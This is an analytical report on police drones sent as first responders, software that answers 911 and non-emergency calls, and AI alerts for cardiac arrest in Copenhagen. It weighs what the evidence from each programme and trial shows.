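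Sometimes a drone's video clearly shows that a reported threat is not real. In 2019 callers in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun, and the drone pilot saw him light a cigarette with it. Usually, though, officers are cancelled because the pilot sees nothing wrong, which is weaker evidence. Chula Vista's pilots are most likely to close reports of disturbances and suspicious people, and requests for welfare checks.

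### What the programmes report

Nearly all the published results come from the agencies that run the drones. Chula Vista Police Department (2026) has by far the longest record. Fresno's figures come from The Fresno Bee's *Calif. Police Department Expands Drone Program to Assist Officers* (2026), and Bloomington's from the City of Bloomington's *Police drones offer a new view for public safety*. The drone maker Brinc published Schenectady's figures in *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026). Only Montgomery County's figures come from an outside researcher.

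| Programme | Flights or calls | Drone arrived first | Closed without an officer | Who produced the figures | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista, 2018 to May 2026 | 25,000 | 69% | 19% | Police | None |
| Schenectady, 2025 to June 2026 | 1,529 | 57% | 33% | Police, published by drone maker | None |
| Fresno, from March 2026 | 275 | – | About 20% | Police | None |
| Bloomington, two weeks in 2026 | 396 | 47% | – | City | None |
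| Montgomery County, December 2025 to April 2026 | 652 | 74% when patrol also went | 19.5% | University researcher | Randomised trial |

In the programme's first two years, Chula Vista's pilots closed 589 of about 2,500 calls, or 24 percent, according to the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service* (2020). Since then the share has been about 18 percent. A sergeant told Government Technology that the department had stopped sending drones to some kinds of call because of privacy concerns, which may partly explain the drop.

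Oceanside, also in southern California, began with one drone on top of City Hall. KGTV reported that, before the launch, police thought the programme could cut their average response time from around five minutes to 60–90 seconds. The first phase halved response times for top-priority calls, and the city is adding two drones, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026). Halving is a smaller improvement than police had forecast, and both figures probably count the drone's arrival as the response. There seems to be no public count of Oceanside's drone flights or of the calls its pilots closed. Before the launch, Police1 quoted a police lieutenant as saying that drones in other cities resolved more than 20 percent of 911 calls.

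### Why a drone's arrival is not an officer's arrival

Sources report at least three different arrival times for Chula Vista's drones. The police department gives an average of 97 seconds. Government Technology calculated about 3.5 minutes for top-priority calls in 2024, against nearly 8 minutes for patrol cars. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives 4 to 5 minutes for drones and 6 to 9 for officers.

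The 97-second figure is low partly because it covers only flights on which the drone arrived before patrol. Suppose a drone takes two minutes on half its flights and eight on the other half, while patrol cars always take five. Both average five minutes, but a department that counts only the flights on which the drone arrived first will report a drone response time of two minutes.

Agencies measure response times from different starting points. WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024) reported an average drone response time of just over one minute from Montgomery County's public dashboard, while a later trial there found a median of 4.6 minutes from the call. The dashboard probably counted from take-off. An officer's response time, if measured from the call, includes the wait for an officer to become free.

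The calls also differ in timing and weather. One of Chula Vista's two pilots works from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays and the other covers weekends until midnight, so drones don't fly on most nights. They also don't fly in bad weather, which is rare in Chula Vista. The US Justice Department's COPS Office considers the city particularly well suited to drones, partly for that reason.

Even if drone and officer response times were measured in the same way on the same calls, a drone's arrival would not give the caller the same help as an officer's. A drone gets a camera to the scene early, but it can't arrest an intruder or stop someone's bleeding. Chula Vista's acting police chief, Dan Peak, says that in an emergency "you still need a real police officer to show up on scene."

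### The trial in Montgomery County

The best evidence so far is a trial that Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, ran with the Montgomery County police. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes it as the first randomised trial of these programmes. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. Almost half the drones arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer, so much of their advantage came from not waiting in the dispatch queue.

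Response times also improved on calls that no drone attended, which Mourtgos takes as a sign that drones relieved patrol officers. This would be the most valuable result for a short-staffed force, since it is the reverse of what happened with Chicago's sensors. But pilots closed only about 127 calls in five months, or less than one a day, which seems too few to speed up responses across a whole county. The effect may have been confined to the area around the launch sites, or drones may also have shortened calls that officers attended. The university's summary omits margins of error and how the trial assigned drones, so a force would need the full results before relying on this finding.

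*Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) is the advance registration of a second experiment, which San Francisco's police planned for the summer of 2026. Pilots flip a coin to decide whether a drone will handle a low-priority call, and the study also compares these calls with those in a district without drones. The second comparison is important because officers freed up by drones can answer any call in their district, including those the coin toss did not assign to a drone. One weakness is that the department is evaluating its own programme, and another is that pilots could repeat a coin toss if they disliked the result. The study also measures waiting time from dispatch, which leaves out the earlier stage where Montgomery County's drones saved so much time. The registry entry contains no results.

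*Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), a more sceptical review from the University of California, Berkeley, came out before the Montgomery County results. It advised the city of Berkeley to reject drones, partly because no good evidence supported the claimed staff savings, which was a fair reading at the time. Its analysis of San Francisco is less persuasive. It found that clearance rates (the share of crimes police solve) had improved less for the crimes to which police often sent drones than for other crimes. But that result depends on the clearance rate for arson, which jumped from 9 to 27 percent in a year, and the comparison reverses without it. Maftah cautions that the figures are descriptive and can't show what drones caused.

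### Time saved or a problem missed

Calls closed without an officer can include three different outcomes. Suppose a neighbour reports shouting, and the drone pilot sees a quiet street and closes the call. If an officer would have found nothing more, the drone saved a trip. But the shouting may have come from indoors and stopped because someone was hurt. A pilot looking down from 200 feet would miss that, while an officer could have knocked on the door. Or perhaps no officer would have gone anyway, because the call was minor and the caller would have given up waiting. In that case the drone saved no staff time, though the caller did get some response.

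Misses of this kind are hard to discover because nobody visits the scene. A small trial will not reliably reveal them. If one in 100 closed calls involved a serious problem that was missed, there would be a 28 percent chance that Montgomery County's 127 closed calls included none.

A drone programme saves staff time overall only if it frees more hours than it takes to run. Chula Vista's programme had flown 20,000 missions by July 2024 and 25,000 by May 2026. That is about 2,700 a year, of which pilots probably closed about 500 without sending officers. If each of those would otherwise have occupied two officers for an hour, the programme saves 1,000 officer-hours a year. *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a San Diego Union-Tribune report reprinted by UAS Vision, describes a team of two full-time officer pilots, a sergeant and a lieutenant, with operating costs of $1.5 million a year. The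 two pilots alone account for roughly 4,000 paid hours a year.

On these assumptions, calls closed without sending an officer save only about a quarter as much time as the pilots spend. The programme has to justify the rest of that time through flights where officers still go. Better information may shorten those calls or prevent a shooting, which is the benefit Chula Vista's police emphasise most, but no one has reliably estimated it. A force can also reduce the patrol time lost by choosing pilots who could not otherwise be on patrol. According to Western City, Chula Vista at first used officers on light duty who could not work in the field.

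### What a sound test would measure

A better test would randomly assign whole shifts in several districts to operate with or without drones. Researchers would compare all eligible calls in the two kinds of shift, including those the pilot chose not to send a drone to. This would prevent bias from pilots picking the calls where a drone is most useful, and would capture any benefit to callers who didn't get a drone.

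The researchers should measure how long it takes from the arrival of the 911 call to get a first view of the scene, and how long until the first person able to help arrives. They should also add up all the staff time, including the pilots'.

To find problems that drones missed, agencies could count repeat calls to the same address over the next day and week, and check ambulance and crime records for the same period. They would need to compare the results with those for similar calls that officers attended, because many addresses have repeat calls whatever the police do. Neither the outcomes listed for San Francisco's trial nor the measures that CJTTEC suggests to agencies include repeat calls.

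A more direct method is to send officers to a random sample of the calls that pilots have closed. Checking one in ten would mean about 50 trips a year in Chula Vista, which even a short-staffed force could probably manage, but it would detect only fairly common errors. If officers found nothing wrong on any of the 50 trips, the true share of closed calls with a missed problem could still be as high as 6 percent.

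### One pilot for several drones

Two rules have affected how many people each drone needs. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) basic rule for small drones, the pilot or an observer has to keep the drone in sight, which usually limits flights to 1.5 miles from the launch site. With a waiver, a pilot at a desk can fly a drone three miles or more away. The FAA simplified these waivers in April 2025 and now approves most within a week. More than 1,000 public safety agencies had one by February 2026, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, although not all have started flying.

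That waiver removes the need for an observer on the roof, but it does not by itself let one pilot fly several drones. Part 107, as the FAA wrote it in 2016, also prohibited that without special permission. In 2021, Chula Vista obtained what it calls a "two-to-one" waiver, which allowed it to launch two drones from each site.

A pilot can supervise several drones only if they can take off, avoid obstacles and other aircraft, hold position and return without help, even if the radio link fails. Chula Vista already has one model that launches, navigates and returns by itself. Adam Bry, who runs the drone maker Skydio, said in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, 2026) that autonomous flight and greater reliability could let agencies expand without one operator per drone. Bry has a commercial interest in this claim. It is believable for flying the drones, but somebody still has to watch the scene.

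Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out to estimate how many robots one operator can control. In its simplest form, it is the time a robot is active divided by the time it needs the operator's attention. Schenectady's drones average 14 minutes in the air per call. If the pilot has to watch the scene for eight of those minutes, fan-out is 14/8, or 1.75, so one pilot can't fully attend to even two drones. With two in the air and the timing of their calls unrelated, both would need the pilot at once about a third of the time.

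Later work by Mary Cummings and colleagues added the time a vehicle spends waiting because the operator is busy, has not noticed that it needs help or is still working out what has changed. In one of their experiments, one operator could manage up to 12 simulated cruise missiles. Those missiles flew themselves and needed only occasional decisions, whereas a drone pilot who looks away from a street for a minute may miss a reason not to close the call.

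Most forces may not need pilots to watch two scenes at once. If Chula Vista's flights are about as long as Schenectady's, its pilots have a drone in the air for about a sixth of their working hours. One pilot could cover more launch sites, or several small towns, and still watch one scene at a time. That would save staff without weakening human oversight, though some calls would have to wait for the pilot.

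### Privacy and the easiest calls to close

EFF objects that drones film back gardens, roofs and windows that a passing officer could not see, often without people noticing. Police can store the footage, share it or search it for number plates. Maftah reports that San Francisco flew most of its missions for property crimes and concentrated its flights in poorer neighbourhoods with many minority residents. Opposition has grown as programmes have spread. *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (Ortiz, 2026) reports an intense backlash over warrantless surveillance.

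Police say they send drones to calls and do not use them for general patrol. Chula Vista publishes a map of every flight, and its pilots keep the camera level until the drone reaches the scene. Montgomery County says its drones do not record sound or use facial recognition. These are real limits, but outsiders can't easily check what the cameras filmed. For about four years, Chula Vista fought a newspaper publisher's request for drone footage, until a court ordered the city to release it.

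Privacy rules also affect how much staff time drones can save. Critics most want to stop drone flights to minor disturbances and welfare checks, which are the calls pilots can most often close without sending an officer. They are most willing to accept drones for emergencies such as fires and violent crime, where officers usually have to go anyway.

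## Automated answering of calls when call-takers are short

Somebody usually has to answer the phone before a police force can send an officer or a drone, and many emergency call centres in the United States are short of people to do it. A survey by the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (IAED, 2023) is a few years old but gives an idea of how severe shortages can get. According to the summary on 911.gov, 271 of 774 centres had at least 30 percent of their posts vacant in 2022, and 105 of those had at least half vacant.

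Some centres now use software to answer part of their calls. The risk depends mainly on which calls the software may close without a person. New Orleans allows this for one narrow kind of 911 call, while San Diego County has a voice agent answer its entire non-emergency line.

### Why the same people answer both lines

Los Angeles police had 92 vacancies for call-takers and dispatchers in October 2025, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Improving 9-1-1 Call Response Times* (2026). Using an Erlang calculator, the police estimated that they need 100 call-takers every 24 hours to meet the national standard of answering 90 percent of 911 calls within 15 seconds. On 4 August 2024, they had 24 people assigned only to 911 and answered 45 percent of calls within 15 seconds. On the same date a year later, they had 34 and answered 65 percent within that time. Recruits take about a year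 to train.

Los Angeles also has other staff who take non-emergency calls, but they must first answer any 911 call that is waiting. Most centres share staff between the two lines in some way. An informal survey by the software vendor Prepared, cited by Police1, found that only about 6 percent have dedicated non-emergency call-takers. Kane reports in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* that Arlington County, Virginia, received 264,414 administrative calls and 78,552 emergency calls in 2022. Its staff spent three hours of each shift on vehicle tows and fire-alarm notices alone.

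A shared pool of call-takers keeps waits short, though having trained emergency call-takers discuss towed cars may look wasteful. Suppose a centre has ten call-takers, each line receives 80 calls an hour, and every call lasts three minutes. The table applies the earlier queueing formula, extended to calls with two priority levels.

| Arrangement | Mean wait on 911 | Mean wait on the non-emergency line |
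|---|---|---|
| Five call-takers for each line | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Ten for both lines, 911 calls first | 12 seconds | 61 seconds |
| The same, with software closing half the non-emergency calls | 3 seconds | 8 seconds |

Splitting the staff makes everyone wait longer, because call-takers on one line can sit idle while callers queue on the other. This supports the Los Angeles police's claim to the city that dedicated non-emergency operators would slow 911. The table also shows why software that answers only the non-emergency line could help emergency callers.

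That benefit is smaller if call-takers interrupt routine calls. In San Diego County, dispatchers put non-emergency callers on hold when a 911 call comes in. Emergency callers therefore wait very little with or without the software, and most of the benefit goes to routine callers. In Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls*, Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the centre, said dispatchers could reach 911 calls perhaps "three or four seconds quicker".

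### New Orleans and the duplicate crash call

One car crash can produce dozens of 911 calls from passing drivers, and someone with a different emergency has to wait behind them. New Orleans has used software to filter these calls since autumn 2023. The agency that runs the city's 911 centre, the Orleans Parish Communications District (OPCD), set out the rules in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), after a newspaper headline claimed that it was.

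The software answers only when every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. By then the centre has notified responders. The software names the location and asks whether the caller is calling about that accident. If the caller says anything other than "yes", in any language, the software returns them to the queue for a human. If the caller says "yes", the software tells them that the centre knows about the crash and that anyone who was involved or has more information should stay on the line, while others may hang up.

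Each condition limits a different kind of harm. The software answers only when every operator is busy, so it never takes a call that a person could have answered at once. The distance rule makes it likely that the call is a duplicate, and if it is, help is already on the way. Under the "yes" rule, silence, confusion or a poor connection sends the caller to a person. That caller loses a few seconds, or somewhat more if they lose their place in the queue. OPCD does not specify whether they do.

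A second crash nearby is the clearest way for the rule to fail. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12 hectares, which can include several city blocks or both sides of a motorway, and traffic backing up behind one crash can cause another. A driver who sees the second crash may not know the exact location, assume the question is about that crash, say "yes" and hang up. The centre then has to rely on another caller to report it. The same could happen if a car at the first crash catches fire after the original report. Asking callers to stay on the line if they have more information helps, but a bystander can't know what earlier callers said.

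Misheard answers are a smaller worry. *You don't understand me!* (2024) compared speech recognition for native and non-native speakers of Swedish and found that software often got very short words wrong for both groups, including "ja" (yes). In New Orleans, if the software fails to recognise a "yes", the caller just goes to a human. The dangerous error is to register a "yes" when the caller said something else, and the Swedish results don't show how often that happens.

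OPCD says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, but it doesn't give an error rate or the number of calls involved. Tyler (2026) reports in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that the centre receives over a thousand emergency calls a day. OECD's *New Orleans Used AI to Answer 911 Calls Without Public Disclosure*, a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, lists no actual harm. That is weak reassurance, since a driver who hung up would rarely learn that the centre had missed a second crash. Still, the rule is well designed because it confines the software to calls where a mistake is unlikely and sends most doubtful cases to a person.

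### Voice agents on the non-emergency line

A non-emergency voice agent has a much wider job, because callers can raise anything. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office received more than 300,000 911 calls and nearly 400,000 non-emergency calls in the year before it introduced one, according to Government Technology's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Of its 115 dispatcher posts, 17 were vacant. The agent, made by Hyper, which Motorola Solutions has since bought, went into 24-hour service in early 2026.

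The agent answers immediately, asks why the person is calling and asks follow-up questions if necessary. It can then give information, send a text message, direct the caller to another agency or put the call through to a person. Callers join the queue for a dispatcher if they ask for one or if the agent can't work out what to do. Similar agents elsewhere transfer emergencies immediately. In Clark County, Washington, the agent also sends the call-taker the details it has gathered, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*.

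Non-emergency callers in San Diego County often used to spend five to ten minutes on hold, but waits seem to have fallen since the launch. On one Tuesday soon afterward, callers the agent sent to dispatchers waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. One day is very little evidence, but a drop is what one would expect. Long waits are common elsewhere too. Toronto's average was 6 minutes 11 seconds in 2025, according to MobileSyrup's *Toronto police will soon use AI for non-emergency calls*.

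It is hard to say how many calls the San Diego agent handles without a person. In the first week it diverted almost 20 percent of non-emergency calls from 911 dispatchers, but some of those calls went to staff in other offices. Motorola Solutions, a vendor, gives a much higher figure in the title of *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*, but does not define "deflect". The 71 percent may include calls that the agent sends to a new team of call-takers who work from home.

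Results from other centres are just as hard to compare. The best-known come from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US government's telecommunications agency. NTIA's *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025) draws on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, so its results are mostly the centres' own accounts. The table also includes figures from an earlier NTIA fact sheet, *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*; Norcross's *Have a non-emergency?* (2026); and FOX 35 Orlando's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls*.

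| Centre | Reported result | Who produced the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Monterey County, California, April 2024 | 2,920 of 9,635 calls (30%) resolved without a call-taker | Centre, published by NTIA |
| Monterey County, longer period | Non-emergency calls down 36% on average | Centre, published by NTIA |
| Jefferson County, Colorado | Administrative calls down 40% at first, then a steady 33% | Centre, published by NTIA |
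| Arlington County, Virginia, first half of 2024 against 2022 | 22,167 fewer administrative calls | County |
| Willamette Valley, Oregon, first month in 2026 | 60.7% of calls handled by the agent | Centre |
| San Diego County, first week in 2026 | Almost 20% diverted from 911 dispatchers | Sheriff's office |
| San Diego County, later in 2026 | 71% "deflected" | Vendor |
| Volusia County, Florida | 98.5% of non-emergency reports "resolved" | County officials |

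Monterey and Jefferson counties both report a reduction of about a third, which is probably the best estimate of what a centre can expect over time. Higher figures come mostly from newer systems, which may be better, but also from short measurement periods or loose definitions. Arlington's reduction is due partly to software and partly to a contractor the county hired to handle tow notices.

Call-takers can spend the time saved on emergency calls. Volusia County has moved several dispatchers from non-emergency to emergency work and reduced overtime, Police1 reports. But an automated agent on the non-emergency line doesn't answer the routine calls that people make to 911. In Peel, west of Toronto, nearly half of the 911 calls in July 2023 were not emergencies, according to The Pointer's *AI is now screening non-emergency calls to Peel Police* (2026).

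Even so, interest is growing quickly. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42 percent of US centres are using, testing or evaluating some kind of AI. The Los Angeles police are more cautious. They told the city in late 2025 that they knew of no non-emergency technology that had worked elsewhere, and they plan to give call-takers AI tools instead of having software answer the calls.

### Emergencies on the wrong line

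None of the results in the table measures missed emergencies. Suppose two centres each use an agent that receives 160,000 calls and closes 100,000 of them without staff. The first agent closes only routine calls, but 100 of the calls closed by the second came from people who needed an ambulance or the police at once. Both centres would report that software handled 62.5 percent of calls. An agent that transfers too few calls to staff will score higher on this measure than a careful one.

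Centres therefore face the same trade-off as with any alert threshold. Motorola Solutions says it achieved its San Diego result by repeatedly identifying types of call that the agent transferred unnecessarily and giving it procedures to handle them. This saves staff time, but each change needs a check that the agent is not also keeping emergency calls from staff. Salt Lake County scheduled its own agent to start on 4 December 2026. Its director told KSL in *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* that the county had chosen a "very sensitive" setting.

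No centre mentioned here has published a measured rate of transfer errors, and the available evidence is a few encouraging anecdotes. A caller in Volusia County described a minor car accident, then mentioned chest pains, and the automated agent transferred the call to 911. A Wisconsin centre's agent also transferred a reporter who claimed chest pain as a test, according to CBS 58's *Waukesha County dispatch center to use AI to answer non-emergency calls*. Chest pain is about the easiest case to recognise, because the caller names a well-known symptom.

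Harder calls are rare and look routine. Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* recounts a vendor's story in which about 600 people called a non-emergency line about a power cut within two hours. One of them needed help because of a life-saving medical device. An automated agent that gave every caller the same information about the power cut would handle 99.8 percent of the calls correctly but miss the most important one.

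Human call-takers also miss emergencies. Before automated agents answered calls, callers to the Willamette Valley centre could wait up to 25 minutes on the non-emergency line, and nobody would know if one of them was having a heart attack. An agent that answers at once might find that caller much sooner, even if it sometimes fails to recognise an emergency. A fair test would count the emergencies found late or missed under each arrangement. It is quite possible that the agents would do better, but no comparison has been published.

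### Accents, languages and tone of voice

Automated agents offer service in 30 to 45 languages, which is an advantage over a centre that has to find an interpreter. But the number of languages doesn't show how accurately the software recognises speech in each one. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

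*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested eleven dictation systems. Error rates were below 5 percent on several European languages but between 49 and 62 percent on Emirati Arabic, although the lack of a standard spelling may explain part of that. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling emergency calls from Caribbean speakers, cites work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois, in which training a speech-recognition system on Caribbean speech cut its error rate from 89 to 30 percent, compared with under 5 percent for standard English.

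These are not tests of the products that call centres use, and an agent may interpret a call correctly despite getting many words wrong. But people with unfamiliar accents will wait longer than others if the agent transfers every caller it can't understand, and are more likely to have an emergency missed if it guesses. San Diego County set up its agent to recognise local names such as "IB" for Imperial Beach, which helps with places but not with accents. In Peel, which has many newcomers, police had only proposed bias testing when their agent launched, and they have not explained how it recognises an emergency.

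Having a person on the call does not always solve the language problem. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) describes a 911 centre serving a city of 900,000, where dispatchers read machine translations of text messages and reply to them. Nobody regularly evaluates the translations, and no human translator checks them. A dispatcher who doesn't know the original language can't notice a fluent but wrong translation.

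Tone of voice and background noise matter too, especially when callers can't speak freely. Brian Carrara, the assistant fire chief in charge of the Willamette Valley centre, told Norcross that the centre's agent can detect anxiety and transfers a call if it detects a gunshot. But *TRIDENT* cites a finding by Deschamps-Berger and colleagues that emotion recognition accuracy fell from 63 percent in the laboratory to 45.6 percent on real emergency calls.

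A system may also detect a sign of danger and fail to act on it. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested 28 general voice systems on scenarios in which a sound should change the decision. On life-safety calls, systems acted on only 40 percent of the danger signs they correctly identified when asked about them separately. All four leading systems recognised the threat behind a silent 911 call, but only one sent help. When a carbon-monoxide alarm chirped behind a caller who wanted to book a furnace technician, none of the 28 took the prescribed action. Products built for call centres may do better because their makers write specific rules for such cases, but buyers should ask to see test results. Another option is to keep a person on the call and have software advise them, as some medical dispatch centres do.

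### How many calls to check

A centre can estimate its rate of missed emergencies by having people listen to a random sample of the calls that the agent closed. If the true rate is p, the chance that n checked calls contain no miss is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 calls and find no missed emergencies. If the true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The audit rules out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, but not lower ones. If the agent closes 100,000 calls a year, it could still miss about 100 emergencies.

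If n checks find no misses, the highest plausible miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take 30,000 checks without a miss. At two minutes per recording, 3,000 checks take 100 hours and 30,000 take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. That is a lot of time for a short-staffed centre, but much less than the agent saves if it closes 100,000 calls.

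The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every miss, which is doubtful when they listen to hundreds of routine calls in a row. Managers could mix in recordings of known emergencies to see how many the reviewers catch. In Volusia County, one supervisor oversees the calls its agent handles, and staff read the agent's reports. Reading is faster than listening, but readers will miss a frightened voice or a word that the software misheard.

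Counting repeat calls would be an easy way to find some misses, as it would be for the calls that drone pilots close, but people who are badly hurt may not call again.

An overall result can also hide a problem in one language. If a language accounts for 2 percent of closed calls, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 60 of them. Even if reviewers find no misses in those 60, the miss rate could still be nearly 1 in 20. But if there are 100,000 closed calls a year, only about 2,000 will be in that language, and one reviewer who speaks it could listen to all of them in about 67 hours.

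## Software that advises medical dispatchers in Copenhagen and Seattle

Some medical dispatch centres use software that listens to emergency calls and advises the dispatcher, who still talks to the caller and decides what help to send. Unlike voice agents, this software keeps a person on every call. Copenhagen and Seattle have both used such software from Corti, a Danish company. In Copenhagen it warned dispatchers of possible cardiac arrests so that help would come sooner. In Seattle it suggests which callers could talk to a nurse instead of getting an ambulance at once. A randomised trial of the Copenhagen warnings found no clear benefit, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Seattle's prompts.

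### From the caller's words to a prompt

The Copenhagen software first turns the call into text with a neural network. A classifier then uses the text to estimate the probability that the patient's heart has stopped. It updates this estimate every second, using everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far, and alerts the dispatcher as soon as the estimate passes a threshold. A high estimate early in the call can therefore trigger an alert even if the caller's next answer lowers the estimate.

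The alert is a conspicuous message on the dispatcher's main screen. It comes without any explanation, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Outside researchers can't examine the model either, because Corti keeps its details secret, according to *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*.

Cardiac arrest is a natural first use because it is rare, urgent and hard to recognise by phone. The patient is unconscious, so the dispatcher has to rely on a bystander's description. Once dispatchers suspect a cardiac arrest, they can tell the caller how to give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR, according to *To explain or not to explain?*. Region Hovedstaden, the regional authority for the Copenhagen area, estimated that neither the caller nor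 the dispatcher recognised about 230 of its 1,300 cardiac arrests a year.

### Faster than dispatchers, but with more false alerts

In the first large test, described in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the software on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. The software detected 84 percent of the arrests, compared with the 72 percent that dispatchers had recognised. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, against 54 for the dispatchers.

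The software also raised more false alerts than dispatchers did. It wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the calls without a cardiac arrest (roughly 2,900 calls), while dispatchers wrongly suspected one in 1.2 percent (roughly 1,300). The software was right in 21 percent of the calls it flagged, and dispatchers were right in 33 percent of the calls where they suspected a cardiac arrest.

The software found 117 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed, while dispatchers found 10 that the software missed. Dispatchers did worse when the caller was not beside the patient and, more surprisingly, when someone had seen the collapse. A likely reason for the second finding is that patients often gasp for a short time after their heart stops, which callers can mistake for breathing.

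These results were promising, but the 84 percent figure comes from complete recordings, including anything said after the dispatcher had to decide. More importantly, the study compared the software with dispatchers but did not test what dispatchers would do with its advice.

### The randomised trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested the software's alerts in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019 (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Each time the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a doctor-staffed vehicle immediately.

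The centre received 226,130 calls, but the software processed only three-quarters of them because its servers were too small and kept going down. The researchers randomised 5,242 alerts, showing 2,581 and hiding 2,661. They then excluded false alerts, repeat calls, calls forwarded from other services and cardiac arrests where someone had already started CPR, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
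|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time until the software's alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Mean time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Recognition differed by 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. Alerts appeared an average of 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, yet dispatchers who saw them were no faster than those who didn't.

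This doesn't prove that the alerts were useless. Dispatchers who saw alerts missed 22 arrests, and they would have missed about 30 at the other group's rate. The true effect may also be larger than the trial's estimate, because dispatchers could learn from the alerts they saw and do better on calls where the alert was hidden. The researchers regretted not giving dispatchers more training with the software. The trial didn't measure survival, so even a clear gain in recognition would have left the benefit to patients uncertain.

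### Why good detection added so little

The benefit of an alert depends on how many of the flagged arrests dispatchers would otherwise miss (m) and how often an alert corrects such a miss (r):

gain in recognition = m × r

When alerts were hidden, dispatchers missed only 9.5 percent of the cardiac arrests the software flagged, so alerts could have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 points, which had looked possible because dispatchers missed 15 percent of the flagged arrests in the 2014 recordings. The trial was too small to detect a more realistic gain reliably. If the observed gain of 2.6 points is real, alerts corrected about a quarter of the misses.

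Dispatchers also had good reason to doubt an alert that contradicted them. Across both groups, the software flagged 54 arrests that dispatchers didn't recognise and 1,519 calls without an arrest to which they had sent less than a full cardiac arrest response. So only about 3 percent of the alerts that contradicted dispatchers were correct, compared with 18 percent of all alerts. Most of the correct alerts concerned arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. Half the alerts were hidden, so the 3 percent figure is only a rough guide to what dispatchers experienced.

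Acting on every alert might still have been worthwhile. Blomberg and colleagues estimate that it would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7 percent, which is 28 extra emergency responses for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. That seems reasonable when ambulances are available, but much harder to justify when other patients are waiting for them.

This choice would be easier if an alert required a smaller response. The 2019 paper suggested using alerts to prompt dispatchers to pay more attention to the patient's breathing and consciousness. Asking again whether the patient is breathing normally takes a few seconds and doesn't require an ambulance. In the trial, dispatchers were instructed to send a full response immediately, which may have made them more reluctant to accept a doubtful alert.

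The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had the opposite problem. They too readily followed wrong advice from a system that had at first always been right. The Copenhagen dispatchers saw alerts that were usually wrong, and they could also draw on a live conversation with the caller. People's response to advice evidently depends a lot on how often it has been right and on what else they know.

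### A second trial, when ambulances run short

No one seems to have repeated the Copenhagen trial. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for studies published from 2021 to August 2026 and found 18, of which only two were randomised trials. Two others evaluated cardiac arrest software already in use. In one, Byrsell and colleagues found that the software detected 86 percent of arrests, in a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. In the other, the arrests the software missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. These problems would mislead a person too, which limits how much the software can add.

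The second randomised trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), examined how dispatchers in two Swedish regions chose which of several waiting low-priority patients would get the next free ambulance. In half the cases, chosen at random, software marked the patient it rated most at risk. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient later found to have the worst vital signs, or to one tied for worst.

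Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3 percent of cases with the software and 62.5 percent without it. Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time. With the software, dispatchers took a median of 96 seconds from the comparison to sending the ambulance, compared with 202 seconds without it, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

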